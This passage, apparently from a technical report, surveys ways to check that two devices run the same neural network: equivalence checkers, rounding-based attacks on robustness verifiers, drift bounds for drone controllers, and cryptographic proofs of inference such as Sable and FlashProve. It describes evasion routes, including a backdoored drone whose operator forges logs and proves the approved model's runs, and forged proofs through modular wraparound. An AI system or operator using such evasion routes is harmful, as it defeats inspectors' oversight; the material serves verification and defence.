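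Emerge runs both programs on an example and looks for intermediate results that match to within about 0.01. Each match suggests a rule, such as that the two operations in GPT-2 always give the same result once the matrix is transposed. Emerge tries to prove the rule with a solver, but if the operation is too complicated for that, it tests the rule on random inputs and accepts it if it passes. It then treats the matched steps as equivalent and works forward through the programs until the final outputs match.

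The check took 11 seconds for a version of GPT-2 with 70 million weights and 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion. But Emerge proved only 64 of the 86 rules it used on five models and tested the other 22. Many of the tested rules were for the fused kernels that compute attention, the central operation in a language model. So the result for a whole model is partly a proof and partly a test. It also covers only the paths through the program that the example inputs triggered. Emerge missed three of the 13 known bugs that Zhan and colleagues collected, two of them because no example reached the faulty branch.

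For an operator with two deployments, Emerge is most useful for finding differences that have nothing to do with hardware. It found eight previously unreported bugs, including vLLM's omission of a scaling step that Qwen1 needs for long inputs. Two devices running the two programs would have disagreed on long documents even with perfect arithmetic.

### Proofs about real numbers and devices that round

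The proof that two copies of one network never differ would apply to the same language model running on an A100 and an H100, but Cooper and colleagues found that those two GPUs often produce different texts. The proof is valid for real numbers with unlimited digits, while the GPUs round their results.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can turn this gap into wrong answers. They trained small image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a tool that is supposed either to prove that no small change to an image alters the network's decision or to find a change that does. They then looked for images where the proof failed in practice:

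1. They dimmed an image step by step until MIPVerify could only just certify it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brought the decision closest to flipping.
3. They nudged the changed image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel at a time, until a rounding error flipped the decision.

Jia and Rinard attacked five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. In 82 of 320 attempts, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. They succeeded in 32 of 64 attempts against the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than ordinary convolution but rounds less accurately, and in 8 of 64 against the most resistant method. The five methods round differently, so Jia and Rinard had to search for a separate image for each one. The same proof can therefore fail on different inputs on different devices.

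An attacker who also chooses the weights can do more. Jia and Rinard built a network containing a unit that, in exact arithmetic, never rises above zero for any permitted input. CROWN, the predecessor of α,β-CROWN, therefore certified the network's decision as stable. On real hardware, rounding pushed the unit above zero for some inputs, and they found images that flipped the decision in all five implementations. They point out that the attacker can also multiply the final scores by ten million, so that a rounding error looks like an ordinary change in the score. An inspector whose tool certifies a network supplied by the operator faces the same risk.

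For tolerance equivalence, the repair is simple in principle. Suppose a verifier proves that the exact outputs of f and g differ by less than ε, and that rounding moves the output by at most E₁ on the first device and E₂ on the second. The real outputs then differ by less than

ε + E₁ + E₂

so a proven gap of 0.010 and rounding errors of 0.001 on each device give a guarantee of 0.012. The hard part is finding E₁ and E₂. They depend on the kernel and the number format, and Jia and Rinard warn that switching to Winograd or to BF16 can invalidate a bound that was correct for ordinary arithmetic. They recommend that anyone who publishes a verifier state which implementations its results cover. Adding a safety margin by guesswork doesn't work, in their view, because an attacker can choose a network that makes the errors larger than the margin.

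Jia and Rinard's other remedy removes the rounding error instead of bounding it. If every value entering a layer is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact sums are all multiples of s₀s₁. If, in addition, no device's error exceeds E and s₀s₁ is larger than 2E, each device can recover the exact sum by rounding its result to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁. With a spacing of 0.01, one device might compute 0.368 and another 0.373, and both would round to 0.37. This effectively turns the network into an integer model, and the conversion may reduce its accuracy.

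### When the network controls a machine

A controller's output changes the state of the machine, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. A tiny difference between two devices can therefore build up over time, so a proof that the controllers agree within a tolerance at each step doesn't guarantee that the machines stay close.

Suppose two identical drones start in the same state and meet the same wind. Their states are x and y, their controllers are f and g, and F(x, u) is the state that follows x when the controller's output is u. Three numbers then determine how far apart the drones can drift:

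- e is the largest difference between the controllers' outputs in the same state: |f(s) − g(s)| ≤ e for every state s.
- b is the gain with which the control enters the next state: |F(s, u) − F(s, v)| ≤ b|u − v|.
- r is the factor by which the first controller shrinks a difference between two states in one step: |F(x, f(x)) − F(y, f(y))| ≤ r|x − y|, with r below 1.

After one step, the difference between the drones is

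F(x, f(x)) − F(y, g(y)) = [F(x, f(x)) − F(y, f(y))] + [F(y, f(y)) − F(y, g(y))]

The first bracket is at most r times the old difference, and the second is at most be. If dₜ is the size of the difference after t steps, then

dₜ₊₁ ≤ r dₜ + be

Starting from d₀ = 0 and applying this repeatedly gives

dₜ ≤ be(1 + r + r² + … + rᵗ⁻¹) = be(1 − rᵗ)/(1 − r) < be/(1 − r)

With b = 1, e = 0.000001 and r = 0.9, the drones' states never differ by more than 0.00001, however long they fly. If the state is a position in metres, that is a hundredth of a millimetre.

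If r is exactly 1, the bound becomes t × be, which grows by the same amount at every step. If r is above 1, the bound is be(rᵗ − 1)/(r − 1), which grows exponentially. With r = 1.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound passes 1 at step 121, about 1.2 seconds into the flight if the controller acts a hundred times per second. The drones may stay closer than the bound, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, but nothing guarantees that they will. More precise arithmetic helps little, since making e a thousand times smaller delays the point where the bound passes 1 by only 73 steps.

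The derivation needs e to hold in every state the second drone may reach. A formal proof can establish this, unlike a test on logged flights. The bound keeps the second drone within be/(1 − r) of the first, so a verifier only has to cover a narrow tube around the states the first drone can pass through.

Finding r is a separate problem. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SABRE, described in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, for a related property, global robustness, which they consider important for controllers. A network is globally robust if any two inputs within a given distance of each other, anywhere in a wide region, lead to outputs within a second given distance. For example, an adaptive cruise control should not brake very differently in two nearly identical situations.

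SABRE tracks the difference between two runs of one network. When its bounds are too loose, it picks a unit and separately analyzes the case where the unit's value is larger in the first run and the case where it is larger in the second. On 817 problems from ACAS Xu and image classifiers, it solved more than tools that split cases within a single run.

Global robustness limits how strongly a controller reacts, but not in which direction. Suppose a machine, left alone, multiplies any deviation by 1.05 at each step, and the controller subtracts 0.15 times the deviation. The combined factor is r = 0.90, so the machine is stable. A verifier given only the 0.15 limit must allow for the controller adding to the deviation, which would make the factor 1.05 + 0.15 = 1.20. It therefore cannot prove that the difference between two machines stays bounded.

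The derivation also doesn't apply to a model that chooses between whole actions, as in the drone experiment by Michelson and colleagues. When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny rounding error can send one drone home and leave the other searching. The difference e is then as large as the difference between the two actions. For such choices, the operator needs to prove decision equivalence.

### Proving that a hidden network passed the check

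All the verifiers described so far need the weights, which an operator may refuse to reveal. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which lets an operator prove that a secret network passed a robustness check. The operator publishes an image, the size of the permitted changes to it, the claim that no such change alters the network's decision, and a commitment to the weights. The operator then runs CROWN on the network, commits to all the intermediate bounds, and gives the verifier a cryptographic proof that each bound follows from the ones before.

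PANDA saves work because checking a bound takes less computation than finding it. For networks that use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU, CROWN searches for a straight line that stays above the curve over some interval. The gap between line and curve can be smallest only at the two ends of the interval or where the curve is parallel to the line, which happens at no more than two points. The proof therefore has to check only these points, at most four, and can leave out the search.

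For a network of 2.9 million weights that reads handwritten digits, the operator took 226 seconds on one processor core to produce the proof, and the verifier took about 10 seconds to check it. Proofs for networks with the S-shaped functions took up to 334 seconds. On networks with 1,024 units per layer, proving took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running CROWN. An earlier system, FairProof, could not finish on the smallest digit-reading network in the comparison, which had layers of 20 units.

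The rounding problem remains because PANDA does its arithmetic in integers. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the floating-point network is robust or, strictly, that its integer version is. In their tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had certified, and on the digit-reading networks its bounds differed from CROWN's by less than 7% on average. They say a rival system called Azkaban does bound the effect of rounding, but its proofs are larger and take longer to produce. The published PANDA code also uses versions of the cryptographic protocols that don't hide the weights, though the researchers expect the versions that do to take only slightly longer.

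As Zhong and colleagues describe them, PANDA, FairProof and Azkaban each prove a property of a single network, so none directly proves that two networks are equivalent. An inspector could still combine two PANDA proofs to compare networks f and g. If one proves that f gives answer c for every image in a region, and the other proves the same for g, then f and g make the same decision everywhere in that region. The inspector learns this without seeing either network's weights.

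PANDA's format could also express tolerance equivalence. Claims in this format set upper limits on weighted sums of a network's outputs for every input in a region. An operator could treat f and g as two halves of one network with a shared input, choose weights that subtract each score of g from the matching score of f and vice versa, and set every limit to ε. Zhong and colleagues tested only robustness claims, so the amount of computation an equivalence proof would need is unknown. The experiments with VeryDiff suggest that treating two similar networks as one large network gives looser bounds than tracking the difference between them directly, so the smallest provable ε might be too large to be useful.

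Either way, the proof would cover only the weights the operator committed to. The drone could still run different weights, so the inspector would also need evidence that the committed network produced the answers the drone acted on.

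## Cryptographic proofs that each device computed the same function

A cryptographic proof of a single run supplies part of that evidence. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights W once. After that, for any input x and random seed r, the operator can send an output y with a proof that

y = F(W, x, r)

where F is a fixed program that computes the model's reply. The inspector needs neither the weights nor a GPU to check the proof. If both drones' operators supply such a proof for the same W, x and r, the two answers must be the same.

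### From two proofs to a comparison

Call the two answers y₁ and y₂. F is a function, so F(W, x, r) has exactly one value, and if both statements are true then y₁ = y₂. Different answers can pass only if the first statement is false, the second is false, or the operator has found a way to open one commitment to two different sets of weights. With s₁ and s₂ for the soundness errors of the two proofs and b for the chance of breaking the commitment,

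P(both proofs pass and y₁ ≠ y₂) ≤ s₁ + s₂ + b

Probabilities add up in this way even when the events are related, so the bound holds even if one dishonest person runs both devices.

Proofs let an inspector examine each device separately, on different inputs and at different times. They aren't needed if the inspector has both devices' answers to the same input and can compare them directly. Suppose an authority approved the first drone in spring, and in autumn the second drone meets an image that the first has never seen. A proof for the second drone shows that its reported action is the one the approved model takes on that image. The first drone would have to take the same action, or its operator could not prove what it did. If a drone has a secret trigger pattern and reacts to it, its action differs from F(W, x, r) and the operator cannot produce a valid proof for that action.

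Both proofs must be about the same F, which includes the order of operations, the rounding rules, the tables and the rule for picking tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system of the same name that proves runs of open-weight language models. Every statement it proves includes a hash of all these constants next to the weight commitment. The inspector must also check that hash against a value that doesn't come from the operator, since an operator who supplies the constants can choose the tables.

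The seeds must also match. In Sable the seed is a hash of the weight commitment, the prompt, the decoding settings and a random number the client picks. If the inspector sends both devices the same request with the same random number, the devices must make the same random draws. But a server can also prove several prompts together, and the seed then depends on all of them. The same prompt in two different batches can therefore get two different replies, both correct.

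F must also have one defined output for each input. Floating-point inference doesn't provide this, so provers replace the network with an exact integer model, which is usually somewhat less accurate.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the work in F is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes far less work than computing it. Take two small matrices, written with a semicolon between rows:

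A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8]

The prover claims that their product is C = [19 22; 43 50]. The verifier picks a random vector, say u = (1, 2), and compares A(Bu) with Cu:

Bu = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

A(Bu) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

Cu = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cu would be (63, 145) and the check would fail.

The verifier must pick u at random after the prover has fixed C. A prover who knew that u would be (1, 2) could write the bottom row as 41 and 51, and the false matrix would pass because 41 + 2 × 51 = 143. If a row of C is wrong by (d₁, d₂), the error goes undetected only when d₁u₁ + d₂u₂ = 0. At least one of d₁ and d₂ is not zero. If d₂ is not zero, then for each u₁ only one value of u₂ satisfies the equation. Provers do this arithmetic modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p, so each entry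 of u has p possible values and a false product passes with probability at most 1/p.

Multiplying two square matrices with 5,120 rows, the width of one model that Solberg tested, takes about 134 billion multiplications, while checking the product takes about 79 million. The verifier still has to read all three matrices, though, and one of them usually holds the weights.

### Reducing the check to a few numbers

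The sumcheck protocol, from 1992, removes most of that reading. Number the rows and columns of C from 0 and write the matrix as a formula in a row number i and a column number j:

C(i, j) = 19(1 − i)(1 − j) + 22(1 − i)j + 43i(1 − j) + 50ij

At i = 0 and j = 1 this gives 22, the entry at the top right. The formula also has values at points outside the matrix, such as C(2, 3) = 100. If the entry 50 were 51, C(2, 3) would be 106. Two different matrices give different values at almost every point, so the verifier can compare them at one random point.

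A and B have formulas of the same kind, and the rule for multiplying matrices carries over:

C(i, j) = A(i, 0)·B(0, j) + A(i, 1)·B(1, j)

Suppose the random point is (2, 3). In this example A(2, k) = 5 + k and B(k, 3) = 8 + 2k. The check then goes as follows:

1. The prover multiplies the two formulas and sends the result, g(k) = 2k² + 18k + 40.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, the claimed value of C(2, 3).
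3. The verifier picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
4. The prover shows that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, whose product is 144.

A prover who claims 106 has to send a polynomial different from the true one, because its values at 0 and 1 must add up to 106. Two different quadratics agree at most at two values of k. Sable draws each random value from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so the false polynomial almost certainly differs from the true one at the chosen k. The prover then needs a false value for A(2, 4) or B(4, 3).

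Each round of the protocol halves the number of terms, so a sum of 1,024 terms takes ten rounds. The last round leaves a claim about the values of A and B at one point each. If a matrix holds weights, the prover opens the commitment to it at that point. If it holds the results of an earlier step, the claim about it starts a new check on that step. Sable therefore works backwards through the model, from the reply to the prompt, which the verifier already has.

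To open a commitment at one point without sending the file, Sable's prover uses a Reed–Solomon code to encode each column of numbers as the values of a polynomial at twice as many points as needed. Changing even one number in a column then changes more than half of its encoded values. The prover builds a hash tree over the encoded columns, and the verifier checks 153 random places in them.

### Rounding and other steps that are not multiplication

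After each matrix product, an integer model has to scale the numbers down, and it also needs functions such as exponentials and square roots. Sumcheck doesn't handle these operations directly, so the prover shows that the values it used for them appear in a fixed public table.

Rounding is the simplest case. Suppose the model divides 1,003 by 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number, which is 63. The prover shows that

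1,003 + 8 − 16 × 63 = 3

lies between 0 and 15. For the answer 62 the same expression gives 19, and for 64 it gives −13, so 63 is the only answer that passes. Checking that a number lies in a range amounts to finding it in a table of the permitted numbers.

For an exponential, the table lists each possible input next to its rounded result, and the prover shows that its input and output appear together in the table. Solberg computes these tables in 64-bit floating point and uses 60 digits to recompute any entry close to a rounding boundary, so that the tables are the same on every machine. Sable combines all its fixed tables into one table of about 67 million rows, which the prover commits to once.

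Billions of values need this check, and Sable handles them together with a method called LogUp. Suppose the prover used the values 3, 3 and 5, and the table contains 3, 4 and 5. The prover counts how often it used each row and shows that

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 3) + 0/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 5)

at a random value of Z. A value outside the table, such as 6, would put 1/(Z − 6) on the left, and no set of counts on the right could match it. Modulo p there is one way around this. If the prover uses the value 6 exactly p times, the terms add up to p/(Z − 6), which equals zero modulo p, and the error disappears. Sable's p is about 2.1 billion, and its proof for a text of 16,384 tokens makes about 700 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, and counts each group separately.

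### Numbers that wrap around the prime

The same arithmetic creates a danger in every other step. Modulo 13, for example, 5 × 4 equals 7, because 20 leaves a remainder of 7. If equations only have to hold modulo p, a prover could exploit such coincidences to pass off a different computation as the correct one.

Older systems avoided most of the problem by using primes far larger than any number in a model. Sable uses a 31-bit prime, p = 2,130,706,433, because GPUs handle numbers of that size quickly. With a prime this small, every quantity needs a proven limit. In Sable's main matrix products, the entries being multiplied lie between −127 and 127 and no sum has more than 32,768 terms, so the totals stay below about 530 million, safely below p.

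Solberg gives an example of a check that would fail without such a limit. Before each main step, the model rescales a row of numbers according to the sum of their squares, which it first multiplies or divides by a power of two to bring it into a standard range. If the sum is 130,050, the honest prover divides by 4 and gets 32,512. A cheating prover could instead multiply by 16,384:

130,050 × 16,384 = 2,130,739,200 = p + 32,767

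Modulo p the result is 32,767, which also lies in the standard range. The equation holds, but the prover has treated the sum of squares as if it were about 2, so the rescaled numbers could be wrong by a factor of about 255. Sable blocks this with one more lookup, which shows that the sum is below 65,536 whenever the prover multiplies. While developing the system, Solberg used a randomized search to find forgeries of this type in another rounding step, then added the limit that now rejects them. In published tests on small models, the verifier also rejected every proof with a single corrupted message.

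### How small the error is

The verifier in these examples picks random values after seeing the prover's messages. A proof that anyone can check later has no live verifier, so the prover derives each random value by hashing everything it has sent so far. A cheating prover can then change a message and hash again to try for a more favorable value. Solberg therefore bounds the error per attempt at 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴, and a cheating prover that computes Q hashes succeeds with probability at most about Q × 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴.

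The largest part of the error comes from the 153 random places. In Solberg's analysis, checking one place fails to detect a badly altered column with probability at most about 0.717, so all 153 checks fail with probability at most about 2⁻⁷³·⁴. Sable also makes the prover solve a puzzle that takes about 2³⁰ hashes before it learns which places the verifier will inspect. This multiplies the work for each attempt by the same factor and lowers the error to 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴.

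For the two drones, suppose a cheater can compute 2⁶⁴ hashes for each proof. Each false proof then passes with probability at most 2⁻³⁹·⁴. The chance of breaking the commitment is about 2⁻¹²⁸ for the same effort and hardly matters. The bound on two different answers passing is

s₁ + s₂ + b ≈ 2⁻³⁸·⁴

or about 1 in 360 billion.

This bound depends on common cryptographic assumptions about the hash function and on one step that Solberg argues for by combining known theorems, since no published theorem covers exactly this design. The relevant term has a margin of about 60 bits, so a modest mistake in that step would not change the result.

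### Sable

Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai, tested Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32.5 billion weights. One GPU with 96 GB of memory took 92.5 seconds to prove a text of 4,096 tokens, of which the last 16 were generated and the rest were the prompt. The proof is about 141 MB, and the verifier checks it in 19 seconds on one processor core. The GPU time costs 6.4 cents at a public rental price.

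Proving took between 41 and 50 times as long as computing the same text with Solberg's serving program, which runs the integer model exactly, and about 90 times as long as ordinary serving software running an 8-bit version of the model. One long text takes longer to prove than several short ones of the same total length, because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones in its text. One text of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, while four separate texts of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds in one proof. A text of 32,000 tokens did not fit in the GPU's memory.

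Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals the encoded weights at 153 new places, and anyone who has seen half of an encoded column can calculate the rest. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal every weight, so a company that used Sable for a secret model would eventually expose it. The system is meant for auditors of open-weight models.

With open weights, an auditor can compute the commitment instead of trusting the operator's. This also matters for soundness, because Sable's guarantee assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, which the proof does not check. But the program that converts the original weights to integers uses floating-point arithmetic, and Solberg warns that it may occasionally round a tie differently on other hardware. A single changed weight would change the commitment, so two honest auditors with different GPUs could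 compute different commitments from the same file. They would need to compare their integer weights to find out why.

### FlashProve

Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that hides the weights, on 2 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare worked on it with Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 17 billion weights. FlashProve works only with models of this type and with texts of up to 1,024 tokens.

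The operator first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5 MB file for clients to download. Each request gets a proof of about 19 MB, which a client can check in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the operator has to make a new one. The limit presumably exists because proofs open more and more of the commitment, which uses up the randomness that hides the weights.

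FlashProve has a throughput of about 110 proved tokens per second on one H100 GPU, but Solberg calculates that a batch of 24 requests takes 223 seconds, so each client waits almost four minutes. Help Net Security reports a per-GPU overhead of about 72 times over ordinary serving software on the same type of GPU, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, specifies that this compares proving with processing the prompt. The main benchmark checks only one generated token per request, so most of a request's 1,024 tokens are not newly generated.

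FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. Anthropic also warned that the time it takes to generate a proof may leak information about the weights, according to Infobae, and the current version has no defence against this.

Ticong writes that the public repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact, and that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services. FlashProve is also separate from the inference verification prototype in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

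### Progress since 2024

The zkLLM system showed in 2024 that proofs could cover language models with 13 billion weights. Solberg compares it with the two newer systems by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of weights each token uses.

| System | Model | Text in one proving run | Time and GPU | Time per weight and token (trillionths of a second) | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
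| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 803 s, A100 | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s, RTX PRO 6000 | 0.69 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, about 16 billion weights used per token | 24 × 1,024 tokens | 223 s, H100 | 0.56 | Yes |

Some of the improvement is due to hardware, since Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100, and they run faster. The systems also prove different things. Sable specifies every rounding step, while zkLLM approximates the non-linear functions without specifying how the served model rounds them, so zkLLM's proofs would not by themselves establish that two devices agree on every token.

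Sable is less efficient on mixture-of-experts models. On one with 30.5 billion weights, of which each token uses about 3.3 billion, Sable took between 3.4 and 6.3 trillionths of a second per weight per token, or 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve. One reason is that Sable's proof must handle the commitment to all the weights, including those that a token doesn't use.

According to Infobae's report on Anthropic's paper, an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Maverick model. That is more than 5,000 times as long per token as FlashProve took, although the hardware may have differed. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but has not published its code.

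### Which tokens a proof covers

The composition argument concerns the whole reply y, so an inspector needs to know how much of the reply each proof checks. Sable checks every generated token. When the model picks tokens at random, the proof also shows that each pick follows from the seed. Sable also checks that the reply ends with an end-of-reply token or at the agreed maximum length. Solberg points out that without this last check, a server could cut a reply short and still prove it, because the beginning of a correct reply is also correct.

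By default, a FlashProve proof checks only that one token is the model's top choice after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser rule that does not require each token to be the top choice. Ticong reports that the optional setting made no measurable difference to speed. According to Solberg, neither setting checks random sampling or whether the reply was cut short.

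| | Sable | FlashProve, default | FlashProve, optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens checked | All | One | All |
| Rule for each token | Top choice, or the pick that the seed determines | Top choice | Looser than top choice |
| Random sampling | Checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Reply cut short | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |

The looser rule breaks the composition argument because it can allow more than one reply. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" and "have" were almost equally probable as the next word. If the rule accepts both, one device can prove a reply that continues with "know" while the other proves one that continues with "have", and both proofs are valid. The inspector learns only that each reply is acceptable under the rule for the committed model. This helps detect a swapped model but doesn't establish that the devices are equivalent.

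The default setting does support the argument, but only for one token. To establish that two devices agree on a 500-token reply, an inspector would need a default proof for each token from each device, or 1,000 proofs in total. At 223 seconds per batch of 24, that is about two and a half hours of GPU time.

### What a proof of a run leaves out

A proof shows that someone with the committed weights ran the computation, but not on which device. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes the same limit in a different system, which checks random parts of a floating-point run. The paper says its guarantee is about a computation record, "not about which GPU executed what". Song argues that a provider could not save money by exploiting this, because recomputing a valid record afterward costs at least as much as running the model honestly.

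A drone operator may want to hide what a drone did. Suppose the drone runs weights that were altered to respond to a trigger pattern. After each flight, the operator runs the approved model on the recorded images in a data centre and proves those runs. For the one image that contained the trigger pattern, the operator changes the flight log to show the action that the approved model would have taken. Every proof passes, so the inspector has a valid proof of an action that the drone never took.

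This gap is smaller for a chatbot, because the client who reads the reply can check the proof of that exact text. On a drone, the operator's own software passes the decision to the motors. The manufacturer could add a component that refuses any action without a valid proof, but current systems are too slow to do this for every action. Sable's prover used 37 GiB of GPU memory and 101 GiB of ordinary memory for its shortest test, and FlashProve's uses about 290 GB of ordinary memory. Small drones don't carry computers with that much memory, and sending each decision to a data centre would delay it by minutes. That delay might be acceptable when approving a change of mission, but not when avoiding a collision.

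The proof also does not show where the input came from. If the operator feeds the model a doctored camera image, a correct run on that image still yields a valid proof. Language models have the same problem with text that the user doesn't see. Sable requires the client to receive every token the model read, including any instructions the server added, and to reject a proof that covers hidden text at the start of the input. Solberg adds that web pages and tool results count as verified input only if the client can check their source. An inspector comparing two devices therefore needs evidence for the input x as well as the output y.

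The largest gap is the runs that nobody proves. When proving a decision costs 50 times as much as making it, proving 1% of a drone's decisions raises the total cost by about half. If the inspector picks that 1% at random after the operator has committed to the full log, a drone that misbehaves 300 times has about a 95% chance of being caught, and one that misbehaves once has a 1% chance. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a provider that routinely uses a cheaper model, but they will probably miss a trigger that fires once. Catching that trigger reliably requires a proof of every decision, and it works only if the operator logs every decision truthfully.

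Such a rule also has to say what happens when a proof is missing, because an honest operator may be unable to produce one. Sable's integer model has no defined output if an intermediate number exceeds the allowed range. Solberg found no such case in about 3.5 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 adversarial sequences, but someone who knows the weights could search for one. The inspector can run the integer model to confirm that this is why a proof is missing, but only if the weights are open. Song points out that when the weights are secret, missing proofs also leak information. Whether a proof exists depends on hidden numbers inside the model, so a client who sends enough requests can learn something about those numbers from the refusals alone.

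Refusals can also bias random sampling. A server could decline to answer when a client's random number would produce an unwanted reply, then wait for a new number. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or commit to their number in advance under an agreement that obliges the server to answer.

### Whether the code matches the mathematics

A soundness theorem covers a protocol, but not necessarily the program an inspector runs. FlashProve defines its protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proves there that true statements pass, that false ones almost never do, and that the proofs hide the weights. It also includes two verifiers. The Lean verifier is slow, but the theorem covers it directly. The C++ verifier is for everyday use, and it gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof. This doesn't rule out a forged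 proof that only the C++ verifier accepts, so an inspector with a lot at stake should run the Lean one.

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code all describe the same system, and says people need to read the Lean statements to check. The repository includes a visual tool for this. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe the model an inspector cares about. Enter.co's *FlashProve* adds that Anthropic credits its own model Claude with improvements to the system, which is another reason for outsiders to read the code.

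The prover has no formal proof of correctness, but this does not weaken soundness. A cheater can write a different prover, so soundness has to rest on the verifier alone. A faulty prover can still harm the operator by leaking the weights or failing to prove an honest run.

Sable has a written soundness analysis and an extensive set of tests, but no machine-checked proof. Such a proof would need to rule out forgeries like the one Solberg found during development. The arithmetic was correct and the program did what its author intended, but one missing limit let a false computation pass. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to notice that a check was missing, which is harder than finding a mistake in an existing check.

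Even a perfect verifier tests only whether y matches the integer model's output. If the drone computes its decisions in BF16, some of its honest actions will differ from that output, and its operator will have no valid proof for them.

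## The gap between the proven integer model and the floating-point model in use

An operator whose drone computes in BF16 needs to know how often the drone's honest actions will differ from the integer model's. Solberg measured this for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and found that the integer model's top choice for the next token differs from the BF16 original's about one time in seven. By the estimate given earlier, switching GPU types during BF16 text generation changes roughly one token in 300. The two figures come from different models and texts, but they suggest that converting a model to integers affects its choices far more than switching GPUs does.

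### Why provers use integers

The check on a matrix product compares A(Bu) with Cu. With exact arithmetic, the two sides are equal whenever C is the true product. If a GPU rounds after each addition, an honestly computed C is slightly off, so the two sides differ slightly. A verifier working modulo a prime cannot allow for a small difference, because remainders have no useful notion of closeness. Provers therefore replace the network with one that uses only integers.

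Replacing floating-point numbers with integers can increase rounding error. For example, if the integer model stores values in steps of 1/128, then 0.1 is 12.8 steps, which rounds to 13. The model therefore uses 13/128 = 0.1015625, which is 1.6% too large. BF16 would store 0.10009765625, which is only 0.1% too large.

Now take a unit that computes 0.1 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 0.4, which is exactly 0.05. In steps of 1/128 the four numbers become 13, 90, 6 and 51, so the unit computes

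13 × 90 − 6 × 51 = 1170 − 306 = 864

Each product is in steps of 1/16,384, so 864 stands for about 0.0527. To pass the result on in steps of 1/128, the model divides by 128 and rounds 6.75 up to 7, which stands for about 0.0547. The answer is 9% too large, but every device that follows this rounding rule gets 7. The order of addition doesn't affect the result, because adding whole numbers requires no rounding.

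The size of the step decides how much a model loses. In the basic method that Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, describe, the step for b-bit numbers is

s = max|X| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

where max|X| is the largest absolute value in the set of numbers X that shares the step. With 8 bits and a largest value of 1, the step is 1/127. If one value in the set is 100, the step becomes 0.79 and 0.1 rounds to zero. Sable reduces this problem by first rotating the network's internal coordinates at random, which spreads extreme values over many units without changing the original function. It also chooses a separate step for each column of weights and each row of activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers.

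### How far the integer models depart from the originals

Solberg compared the integer models with their BF16 originals and with FP8 versions. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format that operators already use to serve models cheaply. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, here a set of Wikipedia articles, so lower is better. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

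| Model | Version | Perplexity above BF16 | Same top token as BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | Sable's integer model | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | | | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | 0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | Sable's integer model | 6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | | | 79.6% | 92.7% |
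| | FP8 | 0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | Sable's integer model | 1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer models lose at most 1.7 points on either benchmark, which many users would accept. But two deployments with similar scores can still behave differently, as in the drone experiment. On GSM8K, the BF16 version of Qwen3-32B solved 54 problems that the integer version missed, and the integer version solved 31 that the BF16 version missed. The integer version solved 23 fewer problems overall, but the outcome differed on 85.

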